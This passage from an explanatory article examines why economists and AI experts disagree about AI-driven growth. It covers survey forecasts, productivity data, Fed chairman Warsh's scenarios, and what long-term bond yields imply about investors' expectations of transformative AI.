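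The two groups also have different daily experiences of AI. AI is very strong at programming, so people who build it see it transform their own jobs. Acemoglu looks at the rest of the economy and sees much less change. He told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. He pointed out that employment in customer service has barely changed in recent years.

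Few academic economists have looked closely at the AI companies. *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, quotes a leading economist who was shocked by how few colleagues had even tried to speak with Anthropic or OpenAI. Two months into the covid-19 pandemic, almost a third of new papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research network, were about covid. The share about AI has grown much more slowly. The article suggests one reason is that covid changed economic data almost overnight, while unemployment in rich countries is about where it was when ChatGPT came out.

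In the survey, AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave them 61%. We would expect a much larger gap if daily experience with the newest models were the main reason forecasters disagree. However, about half of the AI experts were policy researchers, who may see no more of those models than economists do.

No single cause seems to explain why forecasters disagree. Differences in deadlines and definitions probably account for much of the range in published forecasts, and differences in starting beliefs best explain why arguments rarely narrow it. The remaining disagreement is about how fast an economy can change, and only evidence from the economy is likely to settle it.

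### What productivity figures can show

Readers can judge new data against the survey. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain, shows better than output per hour whether AI is making the economy more efficient or companies are just buying more equipment.

| US growth per year | 2025 baseline | Economists expect by 2030 | Economists expect by 2030, if AI progress is rapid |
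|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

According to Ekonomist's *Fed'den 3 aşamalı yapay zeka senaryosu*, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 that productivity growth had been strong in recent quarters but had not yet become a lasting rise. He added that ideas have become harder to find, with American research effort up more than 20-fold since the 1930s and research productivity down by an even larger factor. Warsh considers it an important open question whether AI can reverse this.

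Warsh was hopeful about AI's economic impact. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation*, reports that many of Warsh's colleagues at the Fed are less optimistic. They blame data centre construction for rising inflation, a link Warsh did not mention.

He also described scenarios that the Fed's staff are studying, and stressed that they are not forecasts. Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?* summarises three possibilities:

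- Productivity rises, the economy grows faster than it does now, and employment stays close to full.
- Automation removes many jobs and unemployment rises, although growth is still above average.
- Companies' investments in AI disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. It later recovers without the expected gains in productivity.

The first two scenarios involve faster growth, but Warsh gave no sign that he expects anything like the 26% a year needed for a tenfold rise in ten years. A period of above-average growth would be weak evidence for the tenfold claim. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised total factor productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points, and the gain faded within a decade.

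Data will settle some disputes much sooner than others. The economists' two GDP forecasts for 2030 differ by only 0.8 points a year, and US growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so it would take years to tell them apart. Growth of 15% or 26% would be obvious within a year. Slow growth up to 2030 would therefore be strong evidence against Musk's deadline but much weaker evidence against the tenfold claim itself, especially if nobody had yet built superintelligence or put it to wide use.

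### What interest rates should show

Financial markets offer a way to test expectations now. In early 2023, Trevor Chow, Zachary Mazlish and Basil Halperin, who also co-wrote the survey, argued that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy.

People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. In a standard formula, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

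impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption later, perhaps 1% a year. As in Jones's formula for welfare, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. The danger of extinction raises interest rates, as expected fast growth does, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

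In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors had lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous wealth, were less likely.

This method is good at ruling out certainty of a tenfold rise but poor at ruling out a moderate chance of one. Suppose consumption per person has some probability of rising tenfold over the next 30 years and otherwise grows 2% a year. With impatience of 1% and γ of 1, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

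| Probability of a tenfold rise within 30 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.1% |

A 20% chance of a tenfold rise in living standards raises the bond yield by only 0.6 percentage points. A bond is worth little to someone who has become ten times richer, but it keeps its full value in the more likely case that they haven't. Even if a 30-year bond were worthless in a boom, that 20% chance would lower its price by only a fifth, which would add about three-quarters of a point to its annual yield.

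Real yields on 30-year US government bonds rose from below zero in late 2021 to about 2.5% in late 2025, mostly because of efforts to reduce inflation. A change of 0.6 percentage points could easily go unnoticed among movements of that size. The yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that living standards will rise tenfold by the 2050s, but they are consistent with many investors giving it a one-in-five chance.

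A rise in yields would not be clear evidence either. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push yields up whether or not the data centres pay off, and governments with large debts also push them up. A rise in long-term real yields together with several years of faster growth in total factor productivity would be a stronger signal. Investors could still be wrong about growth, but they would have more money at stake than any forecaster.
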